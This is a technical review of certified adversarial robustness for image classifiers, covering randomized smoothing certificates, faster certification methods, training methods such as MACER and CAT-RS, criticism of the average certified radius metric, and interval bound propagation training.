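### What the certificate covers

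The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier and does not make the base network more robust. If a system certifies an image by smoothing but then returns the base network's prediction on the clean image, that prediction has no guarantee.

The certificate also applies only to a single input, as the system receives it. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Et Tu Certifications*, point out that a certificate cannot show whether someone has already altered that input. If the certified radius exceeds the size of the alteration, the original input lies within the radius and must get the same label. But an attacker who makes a larger change can produce an input that gets the wrong label and a valid certificate.

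The certified radius is an L2 distance. To cover every L∞ perturbation of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it must be at least 1.74, which requires a p_A of about 0.9997 at σ = 0.5.

The certified radius can also be wrong, because the samples may be unrepresentative. With α = 0.001, the procedure returns too large a radius for a given input at most 0.1% of the time. A test set of 10,000 images could therefore have up to ten wrong certificates on average.

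A certificate does not show that the prediction is correct. A base classifier that labels every image "cat" gets the maximum radius on all of them, including those that don't show cats. Certified accuracy corrects for this by counting only correct predictions.

An ordinary network makes a poor base classifier because it was not trained on such noisy images. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, measured the difference on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5. Smoothing certified a correct prediction with a radius above zero for 63.4% of images when the network was trained on noisy images, but for only 8.4% when it was trained without noise. The theorem holds for both networks, but the second one's votes are too scattered for it to be useful.

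### Cheaper certification

Certifying one image took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, on one graphics processor (GPU). At that rate, certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take over 1,500 GPU-hours. Prediction alone took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image with 100 samples.

Certification can use fewer samples without weakening the guarantee. A 2024 method by Václav Voráček uses confidence bounds that stay valid whenever sampling stops, so it can stop early on easy images. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, it took 1.2 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 9.8, with almost the same certified accuracy. Three methods from 2026 drop most or all of the sampling at test time, but each gives up part of the guarantee.

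Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, by Lin and colleagues, replaces the noisy copies with a calculation. It approximates most of the network by a linear function around the input, calculates how the noise would spread the logits, and converts the result into a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of class probabilities. It then draws 100,000 samples from this distribution, which is fast because it doesn't involve the network. This cuts the time per image from 9.8 to 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 10.8 seconds on ImageNet. For one small network on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, the time fell from 691 to 1.4 seconds.

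Lin and colleagues' method produces estimates rather than certified radii, and their own results contradict their statement that it preserves the formal guarantee. The confidence bound covers only the error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution, not the error in the approximation itself, which can be very large. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, their method certifies 75.2% of images at a radius of 1.0 with σ = 0.5, which requires a p_A of at least 0.977. Ordinary sampling certifies 0.0% at that radius. With 100,000 samples, ordinary sampling measures p_A very precisely, so nearly all of the new method's bounds must be wrong. The likely cause is that the linear approximation describes the network close to the image, whereas the noise moves the image about 28 units away.

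*RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network, the surrogate, to predict the outcome of the vote from the clean image alone. The training targets come from running the base classifier on 10,000 noisy copies of every training image. Park and colleagues then compare the surrogate's predictions with real sampling on a separate calibration set, and choose an offset to subtract that is large enough to correct overestimates on most images. If the surrogate predicts a p_A of 0.97 and the offset is 0.02, the radius at σ = 0.25 is 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(0.95), or 0.41.

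One pass through the surrogate replaces 10,000 through the base classifier. The share of images certified correctly drops only slightly, from 70.88% to 70.26% on CIFAR-10 and from 34.75% to 33.91% on CIFAR-100. The preparation takes so much computation that the method saves computation overall only after 50,000 to 100,000 images.

RRISE's guarantee holds on average over inputs, not for each one. The main experiments allow a failure rate of 25%, so the surrogate's bound on p_A may be too high for up to a quarter of inputs. Park and colleagues allowed the sampling method the same failure rate, whereas Cohen and colleagues used 0.1%. Park and colleagues also tested stricter rates, down to 1%, which require a larger offset and can shrink the radii.

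The guarantee also assumes that future inputs resemble the calibration images. Park and colleagues discuss this as a problem of changing data, but the assumption matters more under attack. The surrogate is an ordinary network, and the calibration does not rule out that an attacker could search for and find an altered image on which it is overconfident.

**Proxy certificates.** In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) propose a proxy that adds noise to the input once and approves the prediction if the network's confidence exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, they run the full certificate on a few hundred unlabelled calibration images and check how often the proxy approves images that the certificate rejects. This guarantees that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs will be approved after an attack has changed their label. The guarantee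 covers altered inputs as long as the originals come from the same distribution as the calibration images.

The guarantee survives an attack because the proxy's own approval rate obeys the 1/σ limit. To stay below 5% after a perturbation of size 0.14 at σ = 0.5, the rate on unaltered images must stay below Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − 0.14/0.5), or 2.7%. For a perturbation of 0.5 the limit is 0.4%, and for 0.75 it is 0.08%, which is too low to verify with a few hundred images. The method accordingly loses ground as the radius grows. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50 network, it compares with full smoothing as follows:

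| Radius | Full smoothing, certified accuracy | Proxy, certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 56.08% | 48.53% |
| 0.25 | 53.61% | 41.70% |
| 0.50 | 47.62% | 28.04% |

The proxy's figures count approved correct predictions, which have only the average guarantee. The proxy needs 51 passes through the network, 50 of them to find the label, while full smoothing used 2,000 in this comparison. A system can also run the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects an image. At a radius of 0.14, this approves about as many images as full smoothing and is 2.4 times as fast, but the images the proxy approved still have only the average guarantee.

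The proxy's failure rate can average 5% and still be much higher for a particular class or kind of image, as Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest using the proxy to audit large datasets or to decide which inputs deserve the full certificate. Those uses seem reasonable, but an attacker who can choose which image to alter would look for the kinds on which the proxy fails most often.

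### Should certificates be public?

A certified radius also helps an attacker, who can skip searching inside it. Cullen and colleagues built an attack that uses the radius this way, and the median size of its successful perturbations was more than 10% smaller than that of comparable attacks. The certificates remained valid, since every successful perturbation lay outside the certified radius. But smaller perturbations are harder to notice, so publishing the radius can make a system less secure in practice.

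Cullen and colleagues recommend that operators release only the predicted class. Withholding only the radius is not enough, because anyone who knows p_A and σ can calculate it. But with only the class, honest users cannot tell a prediction with a wide safety margin from one with almost none.

Keeping certificates secret also offers limited protection. An attacker who has the network can run the sampling procedure themselves, and one who doesn't can train a substitute. Cullen and colleagues expect withholding certificates to make attacks harder but not prevent them, and leave the size of that effect to future work.

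## Training a smoothed classifier for a larger radius

At a fixed noise level, the certified radius grows with p_A, so training can enlarge it by making the network classify nearly all noisy copies of an image correctly.

### Training on noisy images

The simplest approach is to add the noise during training. Gaussian training draws m noisy copies of each image and minimises their average loss:

(1/m) Σ_i L(x + noise_i, y)

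The network is normally trained on images with the same level of noise as in certification. Without noise in training, its votes are too scattered to certify much because, as Cohen and colleagues explain, noisy images hardly overlap with the clean ones it was trained on.

Lin and colleagues point out that Gaussian training lowers clean accuracy, and that relying on it means an existing network must be retrained before it can be certified.

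Minimizing −log p, where p is the true class's probability under noise, also doesn't directly maximize the certified radius. Suppose p is 0.30 for one image and 0.99 for another. Raising the first to 0.45 lowers −log p by about 0.4 but certifies nothing, because the class still lacks a majority. Raising the second to 0.999 lowers −log p by only 0.009 but adds 0.38 to the radius at σ = 0.5. Cohen and colleagues suspected that training for certified accuracy at a chosen radius would work better.

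### MACER's loss

MACER, the 2020 method by Zhai and colleagues, puts the certified radius into the loss. It starts from the certified error at a radius ε, which is 1 if the smoothed classifier g fails to give a correct and certified answer and 0 otherwise. There are two ways to fail, so the error splits into two parts:

certified error = [g(x) ≠ y] + [g(x) = y, but the certified radius is below ε]

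Each bracket is 1 if its contents are true and 0 otherwise. The first is the classification error and the second is the robustness error. Neither has a useful gradient, so MACER replaces each with a loss that is at least as large and changes gradually.

For the classification error, it uses cross-entropy. (Strictly, this is an upper bound only with logarithms to base 2, since a misclassified image can have a natural-log loss as low as 0.69.) For the robustness error, it uses a hinge loss, which falls in a straight line as the radius grows and then stays at zero:

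λ · max(ε + ε̃ − certified radius, 0) if the image is classified correctly, otherwise 0

ε̃ is an extra margin and λ is a weight of at least 1/ε̃. If the radius is below ε, the maximum is above ε̃, so the loss is above 1 and is an upper bound on the error.

The certified radius comes from counting votes, and a small change to the weights usually changes no votes. To make the radius differentiable, MACER averages the network's softmax probabilities over the noisy copies instead of counting their top classes. Zhai and colleagues call this soft smoothing and prove that the usual radius formula still holds with the average probabilities in place of p_A and p_B.

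Soft smoothing and vote counting produce different classifiers. To bring the two closer, MACER multiplies the logits by β = 16 before the softmax. With two classes and a logit gap of 0.1, the leading class then gets a probability of 83% instead of 52%. As β grows, the averaged probabilities approach the vote shares. Zhai and colleagues found that training stayed stable if they applied the large β only to the robustness loss. They computed their published radii with Cohen and colleagues' procedure, which counts votes.

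The formula for the radius contains Φ⁻¹, whose slope grows without limit as a probability approaches 1. The slope is 2.5 at a probability of 0.5, 37 at 0.99 and 297 at 0.999. If the classifier assigns almost all noisy copies of an image to the same class, that image's gradient could therefore dominate an update or make it overflow.

The hinge prevents this by switching off once the radius is large enough. Write ξ for the difference Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) under soft smoothing. The robustness loss then becomes

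(λσ/2) · max(γ − ξ, 0)

with γ = 2(ε + ε̃)/σ. Zhai and colleagues set γ to 8, so an image stops contributing when its soft radius reaches 4σ. That is slightly above the ceiling of 3.8σ that 100,000 samples can certify, so the hinge discards almost nothing that certification could reward. With two classes, the slope at the cut-off is about 7,500. This is finite, as they prove, but hardly small.

At σ = 0.5, Zhai and colleagues use λ = 4, which makes the factor λσ/2 equal to 1. With two classes, the losses are then as follows:

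| Average probability of the true class | Cross-entropy | Robustness loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.60 | 7.75 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 5.44 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 3.35 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 1.82 |

Raising the probability from 0.90 to 0.99 lowers the robustness loss by 2.09 and the cross-entropy by only 0.10. MACER therefore keeps improving predictions on images where Gaussian training would make little further progress. Oddly, the total loss jumps by almost 8 when an image becomes correctly classified. This does no direct harm, because the gradient doesn't include the jump and both losses push a correctly classified image further from the boundary. But the robustness loss doesn't help correct a misclassified image.

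### One MACER update

With the settings for CIFAR-10, an update goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of labelled images and make 16 noisy copies of each.
2. Run the network on all the copies and average the softmax probabilities for each image.
3. Compute the cross-entropy of the averages.
4. For each image whose true class has the highest average, find the runner-up class and compute ξ.
5. Add the robustness loss for those images and update the weights.

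Step 3 takes the log of the average probability, whereas Gaussian training averages the log probabilities. If the classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.9 on one noisy copy and 0.1 on another, the loss is 0.69 in MACER and 1.20 in Gaussian training, so MACER penalises an occasional low probability less. The two methods are the same when there is a single copy and λ = 0.

More copies generally gave better results, but resource limits restricted ImageNet training to two per image. Increasing λ lowered clean accuracy but raised certified accuracy at large radii.

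### SmoothAdv and MACER's results

The main alternative to MACER at the time was SmoothAdv, which Hadi Salman and colleagues proposed in 2019 and which applies adversarial training to the smoothed classifier. Each update first searches for a small perturbation that lowers the true class's average softmax probability over several noisy copies of the image, then trains the network on noisy copies of the perturbed image. The certificate doesn't depend on the attack, so a weak attack makes training less effective but doesn't invalidate the certified radius. Training takes a lot of computation because every attack step needs gradients through all the noisy copies.

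To compare methods by a single number, Zhai and colleagues introduced the average certified radius (ACR), the mean certified radius over the test set with misclassified images counted as zero. It equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. They reported these results for CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5:

| Training | ACR | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 1.5 |
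|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.491 | 65% | 41% | 23% | 9% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.709 | 50% | 44% | 38% | 29% |
| MACER | 0.726 | 66% | 53% | 38% | 19% |

MACER had higher certified accuracy than Gaussian training at every radius. Compared with SmoothAdv, its accuracy was higher at small radii, equal at 1.0 and ten points lower at 1.5. Results on ImageNet at σ = 0.5 were similar, with an ACR of 0.831 for MACER, 0.815 for SmoothAdv and 0.720 for Gaussian training. At σ = 1.0, MACER and SmoothAdv performed almost equally on both datasets.

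MACER was also faster than SmoothAdv. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, an epoch on one graphics processor took 504 seconds for MACER, 1,990 for SmoothAdv and 31 for Gaussian training. MACER ran for 440 epochs and the others for 150, so total training time was 62 hours for MACER, 83 for SmoothAdv and 1.3 for Gaussian training. When Zhai and colleagues stopped MACER after 150 epochs too, it performed about as well as SmoothAdv in a quarter of the time. On ImageNet, MACER needed 118 hours on four processors and SmoothAdv needed 193.

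### Consistency regularisation and CAT-RS

Jongheon Jeong and Jinwoo Shin's consistency regularisation (2020) adds a penalty to Gaussian training when the noisy copies of an image get different predictions. It averages the class probabilities over the copies and measures the KL divergence between this average and each copy's probabilities. A second term encourages the average to be confident in one class. The method does not use attack steps, which account for most of SmoothAdv's computation, or the slope of Φ⁻¹, which causes MACER's numerical problems.

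CAT-RS, which Jeong and colleagues published in 2023, trains differently on each image depending on how confidently the network classifies noisy copies of it. If the true class has a low probability under noise, the method tends to train only on the copies with the smallest loss. If the probability is high, it adds a loss on the worst noise that an attack can find close to the sampled noise, with the aim of removing the remaining errors on these easier images.

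### The case against the average certified radius

This division of effort raises the ACR but may not produce a better classifier. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, argue that the field should abandon the measure. Of the 13 papers they reviewed from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024, ten proposed a customised model and claimed the best results so far. Seven of those ten based the claim on ACR without showing higher certified accuracy at every radius.

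Their first argument is that a constant classifier can have an arbitrarily high ACR. One that labels everything "cat" gets the maximum radius on every real cat, and more samples raise that maximum without limit. Take a test set with equal numbers of cats and dogs and a noise level of σ = 1. Sun and colleagues compare the constant classifier with one that has a p_A of 0.9 and the right answer on every image:

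| Samples per image | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, p_A of 0.9 everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

Beyond 200 samples, the constant classifier always ranks first, although it misclassifies every dog. As the number of samples grows, the ranking also changes twice, so ACR figures computed with different numbers of samples aren't comparable.

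This matters less on real benchmarks. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, with ten equally common classes and 100,000 samples per image, a constant classifier would score 0.19. It would need more than 10²⁹ samples per image to match Gaussian training's 0.562.

The second argument, which applies at ordinary budgets, is that ACR increases far more from improvements on easy images than from improvements on hard ones. At σ = 1, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the radius from 2.3 to 3.0. Raising the true class's probability from 0 to 0.76 adds the same amount, and the increase from 0 to 0.5 adds none of it. As p_A approaches 1, the radius grows more than 1,000 times as fast as p_A.

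### Who gains and who loses

Sun and colleagues' third argument is that training methods have followed this incentive. They measured how strongly easy images (p_A above 0.5) and hard images (p_A below 0.5) affect the weights, using the average length of the gradient. In the last column below, a ratio above 1 means that easy images pull harder. All the figures are for CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, and they did not measure the ratio for MACER:

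| Training | ACR | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 1.75 | Easy-to-hard gradient ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 4.8% | 0.45 |
| MACER | 0.680 | 64.7% | 49.5% | 34.0% | 12.0% | – |
| SmoothAdv | 0.684 | 65.3% | 49.9% | 33.7% | 12.9% | 1.00 |
| Consistency | 0.716 | 64.1% | 50.3% | 35.9% | 16.0% | 0.78 |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 20.6% | 4.28 |

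Every method with a higher ACR than Gaussian training has lower clean accuracy. Out of 10,000 test images, CAT-RS classifies 640 fewer correctly than Gaussian training but certifies 1,480 more at a radius of 1.0. The newer methods also leave more images with a p_A near 0 and more with a p_A near 1 than Gaussian training does. Sun and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system that scores well on ACR but never learns certain difficult faces.

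Choosing a model by ACR can encourage this trade. Zhai and colleagues chose the SmoothAdv model with the highest ACR from hundreds of candidates. It scored 0.709 but had a clean accuracy of 50%. The SmoothAdv model in Sun and colleagues' table has an ACR only 0.025 lower and a clean accuracy 15 points higher.

It is harder to show that the metric caused the shift. MACER's loss closely resembles ACR, but the other methods optimise different quantities. Any method that certifies larger radii also has to work on easy images. At σ = 0.5, a radius of 1.0 requires a p_A of at least 0.977, so an image with a p_A of 0.3 is far from being certified at that radius. Someone who needs protection at that radius would reasonably want training to concentrate on images that can reach it.

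The table also shows how much these comparisons depend on the baseline. Gaussian training's ACR was 0.491 in Zhai and colleagues' paper and is 0.562 here, where training used four noisy copies per image. MACER's ACR fell from 0.726 to 0.680, so its lead over Gaussian training shrank from 0.235 to 0.118, which is still large.

### Discarding the hard images

To show how far ACR can rise without any attention to hard images, Sun and colleagues made three changes to Gaussian training:

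- **Discarding.** After a warm-up period, they remove every training image whose p_A is below a threshold.
- **Reweighting.** Every ten epochs, they estimate each image's certified radius from 16 noisy copies and show images with larger radii more often. The easiest images appear about 1.6 times as often as the hardest remaining ones.
- **Adversarial noise.** If the network classifies a noisy copy correctly, an attack changes the direction of the noise but keeps its length, until the network errs or the attack runs out of steps. Gaussian noise of a given length is equally likely in every direction, so the altered noise is as probable as the original.

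Together these reach an ACR of 0.760 at σ = 0.5, slightly above CAT-RS. The gap is wider at σ = 1.0, where they reach 0.844 and CAT-RS reaches 0.815. On ImageNet the combined method falls short of the best earlier method, achieving between 85% and 97% of its gain over Gaussian training.

Discarding alone doesn't achieve this. The contribution of each change on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5 is more informative than the final score:

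| Changes to Gaussian training | ACR | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 4.8% |
| Discarding | 0.627 | 68.4% | 49.5% | 29.0% | 7.0% |
| Discarding and reweighting | 0.672 | 68.5% | 51.0% | 32.4% | 9.3% |
| Adversarial noise | 0.701 | 63.4% | 49.1% | 34.5% | 16.5% |
| All three | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 23.0% |

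(The first row comes from the main comparison. The paper's breakdown of the three changes lists a weaker Gaussian baseline, with an ACR of 0.525, and does not explain the difference.)

Discarding and reweighting are the most direct ways of ignoring hard images, yet here they lower clean accuracy by only 0.2 points and improve certified accuracy at every radius above zero. The large loss of clean accuracy appears only with adversarial noise. This partly conflicts with the claim that ACR rises at the expense of hard images. The network may have been unable to classify many of the discarded images at this noise level anyway. At σ = 1.0, however, discarding alone lowers clean accuracy from 51.5% to 46.8%, so the loss depends on the noise level.

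Sun and colleagues acknowledge that existing methods made real progress by raising certified accuracy at large radii, but they object to summarizing the whole curve in one number. They recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius, and the full distribution of p_A estimated from a large number of samples. If one model has more correctly classified images than another above every level of p_A from 0.5 to 1, it is better at any sampling budget. When the curves cross, as they do here, neither model is better overall, and users have to decide which radius matters to them.

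### Newer training methods

Three of the critique's four authors later let the noise level vary between images, because some images stay recognisable under heavy noise and get their largest radius there, while others need light noise. But the usual certificate applies only to a fixed noise level, and an attacker who could change the level might also change the classifier's answer.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) solves this with two smoothed networks. The first chooses the noise level and certifies a radius within which that choice can't change. The second classifies the image at that noise level and certifies a radius for the label. The final certified radius is the smaller of the two, because the noise level is constant within it and the ordinary theorem applies.

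The failure probabilities of the two certificates add up, so each is allowed half the total. This lowers the largest certifiable radius only slightly, from 3.81σ to 3.79σ. The first network's training labels come from certifying every training image at each candidate noise level, using only 100 noisy copies, and choosing the level that gives the largest radius. The two networks are then trained in turn.

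On CIFAR-10, the method improved certified accuracy over earlier methods that adapt the noise by a relative 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% at radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. On ImageNet, the gains were 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. The method takes about 60% more computation at test time than standard smoothing. Both of its networks rely on a pretrained denoiser to clean the noisy images first. These gains don't show how the method compares with CAT-RS at a fixed noise level.

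A denoiser makes errors, so the classifier that follows it receives images that differ from ordinary ones. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier adversarially against these errors and reports that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises by 2.7% at a radius of 0.75 and by 3.8% at 1.0.

*Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (Jin, Yi and Huang, 2025) proves a bound on test error that holds within a certified radius. Both the bound and the radius depend partly on the spectral norm of each layer's weights, which is the most the layer can stretch an input. This norm is larger when a layer's weight vectors point in similar directions. For two vectors of length 1, it is 1.41 if they are identical and 1 if they are at right angles. Jin and colleagues therefore add a penalty on similar directions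 to training with Gaussian noise. The penalty takes little computation because, under Gaussian inputs, the correlation between two outputs of a linear layer equals the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors.

*CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) trains several networks, each at a different noise level. With a base level of 0.5, the levels range from 0.25 to 0.75. A teacher network receives the clean image, and the others learn to reproduce its class probabilities from noisy copies. The networks vote at test time, and one version gives more weight to those with higher certified accuracy on held-out images. Sadig and colleagues report higher certified accuracy on average than their baselines on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, and the required computation grows with the number of networks. They also present the noise as a way to hide gradients from attackers, but the certificate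 doesn't depend on this because it holds however the attacker searches.

### How HyCAS certifies a radius of 2.0

In *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026) report certified accuracy for their network design, HyCAS, at a radius larger than smoothing with 100,000 samples can certify. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, where the limit is 1.91, they report 12.5% certified accuracy at a radius of 2.0. At σ = 0.25, where the limit is 0.95, they report 8.5% at the same radius.

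HyCAS can exceed the limit because it has a second certificate. It replaces each convolutional layer with three parallel streams. One limits how far the layer can stretch its input, one uses freshly drawn random filters, and one removes fine detail. Random masks then scale the outputs. Dhar and colleagues train the network on Gaussian noise and state that its logits, averaged over the internal randomness, have a Lipschitz constant of at most 2. If each logit changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, the gap between the top two closes by at most 4, so

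certified radius = (largest logit − second-largest logit) / 4

This formula contains no σ, and the radius it gives has no upper bound. A logit gap of 8 gives a radius of 2.0. The published algorithm computes both this radius and the smoothing radius, then returns the larger one with its label.

The two certificates apply to different classifiers. The smoothing radius is for the majority vote over noisy images, and the logit radius is for the network's average logits on the image without input noise. Each can be valid for its own classifier, but the larger radius is not valid for a system that switches between them.

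Suppose both classifiers answer "cat", with a smoothing radius of 1.5 and a logit radius of 2.1. HyCAS reports the larger radius, 2.1. If an attacker moves the image by 1.9, the logit radius for "cat" may fall to 0.2. The majority vote may have changed to "dog" at a distance of 1.5, giving "dog" a smoothing radius of 0.4 at the new position. In that case, the algorithm returns "dog" because its radius is larger. The combined system is guaranteed only up to 1.8, the average of the two original radii. Using the same classifier for every image would avoid the problem, but certified accuracy would then depend on that classifier alone.

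The Lipschitz constant also needs checking. Dhar and colleagues prove that a single block's constant is at most 2, but stacking blocks multiplies these limits, so ten blocks could reach 1,024. Their training procedure multiplies the limits together and scales down the last layer until the total is 2. This correction is sound, but it shrinks the logit gaps by the same factor. The CIFAR-10 network has more than a hundred convolutional layers, so at a limit of 2 per block the certified radius would be too small to be useful. The reported radii are possible only if additional scaling keeps each block's limit very close to 1, and the paper does not give the values.

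Some of the baselines in the paper cannot be right. For ImageNet at σ = 0.5, it lists Gaussian training at 45.9%, 36.8% and 28.7% for radii of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Cohen and colleagues obtained nearly the same percentages at 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, so the paper lists the baseline results at half their true radii. At a radius of 1.5, this inflates HyCAS's lead from about 4 points to almost 33. On two medical datasets, the paper reports certified accuracies of 10.5% and 15.7% at a radius of 1.0 for plain smoothing with σ = 0.25, but that radius is larger than the method can certify at this noise level.

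Dhar and colleagues compare HyCAS with neither MACER nor CAT-RS. Placed beside Sun and colleagues' figures for CAT-RS, the CIFAR-10 results at σ = 0.5 look less decisive:

| Radius | HyCAS | CAT-RS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.7% | 62.3% |
| 0.5 | 54.8% | 50.5% |
| 1.0 | 36.8% | 38.5% |
| 1.5 | 23.4% | 27.1% |
| 2.0 | 12.5% | 0% |

HyCAS leads at small radii, perhaps because its second classifier receives the image without input noise, but it falls behind at 1.0 and 1.5. It leads at 2.0 only because CAT-RS cannot certify a radius that large at this noise level; at σ = 1.0, CAT-RS certifies 19.3% at that radius.

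At a radius of 0.75, adding the components of HyCAS one at a time raised certified accuracy from 32.4% to 44.3%. Dhar and colleagues attribute the gain to the design, but they don't separate the design's effect from the benefit of picking the larger of two radii. HyCAS also makes each pass through the network take about 15 times as long, and certification needs 100,000 passes per image.

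## Certificates without sampling: interval bounds and Lipschitz networks

Randomized smoothing certifies a majority vote, which takes thousands of noisy copies of each image to estimate. Interval bounds and Lipschitz networks certify the network itself, and their guarantees are deterministic. Interval bound propagation (IBP) bounds how far a perturbation can move each neuron's value. A Lipschitz network has built-in limits on how fast its logits can change. In practice, both methods work well only if the network is trained for them.

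### Interval bounds through a small network

IBP, which dates from 2018, replaces every number in the network with an interval that must contain it. Under an L∞ perturbation of size ε, an input value x becomes the interval from x − ε to x + ε. A linear layer with weights W and biases b transforms the centres μ and half-widths r of its input intervals like this:

μ_new = Wμ + b

r_new = |W| r

Here |W| is W without its minus signs, because a weight of −2 widens an interval as much as a weight of 2 does. The ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero, acts on each end of the interval separately.

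Take a network with two inputs, two neurons and one score, where a positive score means the correct class:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

score = h₁ + h₂ − 0.5

For the input (1, 0) and ε = 0.6, the intervals are as follows:

| Quantity | Clean value | IBP interval | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0.4 to 1.6 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| x₂ | 0 | −0.6 to 0.6 | −0.6 to 0.6 |
| x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ | 1 | −0.2 to 2.2 | −0.2 to 2.2 |
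| h₁ and h₂ | 1 | 0 to 2.2 | 0 to 2.2 |
| Score | 1.5 | −0.5 to 3.9 | 0.3 to 2.7 |

The bounds are exact for each neuron alone and become loose only when the score combines the two. Neuron h₁ reaches zero only if x₂ is negative, and h₂ only if x₂ is positive, so they cannot both be zero at once. IBP bounds the score as if they could. The prediction is safe, since the score never falls below 0.3, but IBP cannot prove it. In a deep network the bounds loosen in this way at every layer, and the error grows exponentially with depth.

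A complete verifier can settle such cases by considering each ReLU's active and inactive states separately. If both neurons are active, the score is 2x₁ − 0.5, which is at least 0.3. If x₁ + x₂ is negative, x₁ − x₂ must be above 0.8, so the score is again above 0.3. The same holds by symmetry if x₁ − x₂ is negative, and the two expressions can't both be negative. But every neuron that could be either active or inactive may double the number of cases, so verifiers combine this splitting with approximate bounds and stop at a time limit.

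### Training on the bounds

IBP training computes the cross-entropy on the worst logits that the intervals allow, which are the lower bound for the true class and the upper bounds for all the others. The resulting loss is never smaller than the loss under the worst allowed perturbation. PGD gives a loss that is never larger, so the truth lies between them:

PGD loss ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ IBP loss

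Training begins with clean images and raises ε gradually, because starting at the full ε would make the intervals far too wide to learn from.

Without such training, the bounds are of little use. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) notes that IBP fails to certify classically trained networks. Adversarially trained networks are hard to certify even with complete verifiers. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) put the certified accuracy of such networks at about 0%, because their verifier proved none of the first ten images safe within 1,000 seconds per image.

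### The tightness paradox

Training methods that rely on IBP, the loosest of the common bounds, have given the best results. Researchers call this the paradox of certified training, because tighter bounds are closer to the true worst-case loss and would be expected to train better networks.

This is partly because tighter bounds are harder to optimise. A common relaxation places a straight line below the ReLU, with a slope of 0 or 1, whichever leaves less area between the line and the curve. If a neuron's interval runs from −1 to 0.99, the slope is 0. If a small weight change moves the upper end to 1.01, the slope jumps to 1, and the line's value at −1 jumps from 0 to −1. Gradient descent works poorly with such jumps. IBP's bounds change smoothly enough to avoid them.

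During IBP training, the network also adapts in a way that makes the bounds more accurate but restricts the network. If the second neuron in the example computed 2x₁ + x₂, both neurons would be lowest at the same corner of the input region, and IBP would be exact. But then neither neuron would respond to the difference between the inputs, which is how a network detects an edge in an image.

Mao and colleagues measured this restriction by comparing the width of the best possible bounds with the width of IBP's bounds. At small perturbation sizes, IBP was loosest for the networks with the highest certified accuracy. At large sizes there was no clear pattern, and careless loosening could lower certified accuracy.

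The paradox also has exceptions. CROWN-IBP tightens the final bounds with linear relaxations. In Mao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, it certified more images than IBP at 2/255 (57.11% against 55.99%) but fewer at 8/255 (32.59% against 35.28%).

### Mixing attacks with bounds

Newer methods aim for a loss between the PGD and IBP values. SABR, from Mark Niklas Müller and colleagues in 2023, first attacks the image and then applies IBP to a small box around the attacked point. MTL-IBP, from Alessandro De Palma and colleagues in 2024, takes a weighted average of the two losses:

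(1 − α) · PGD loss + α · IBP loss

In the two-neuron example, PGD moves the input to (0.4, 0), where the score is 0.3. With a box one-fifth the original size, shifted to stay inside the original region, SABR's lower bound on the score is 0.06. The losses are then:

| Training loss | Lowest score used | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| MTL-IBP with α = 0.1 | – | 0.60 |
| SABR with a one-fifth box | 0.06 | 0.66 |
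| IBP | −0.50 | 0.97 |

The true worst-case loss here is 0.55, so both mixtures are much closer to it than IBP is. Neither proves anything about the whole region, but training doesn't need a proof because a verifier checks the finished network. TAPS, another method from 2023, applies IBP to the first part of the network and PGD to the rest, so that their errors partly cancel. STAPS combines TAPS with SABR's small box.

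### AD-CERT: learning from a robust teacher

AD-CERT replaces the PGD loss in this mixture with distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's class probabilities. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, use an adversarially trained teacher with the same architecture as the student. Their loss is

(1 − α) · KL(teacher on x ‖ student on x′) + α · IBP loss

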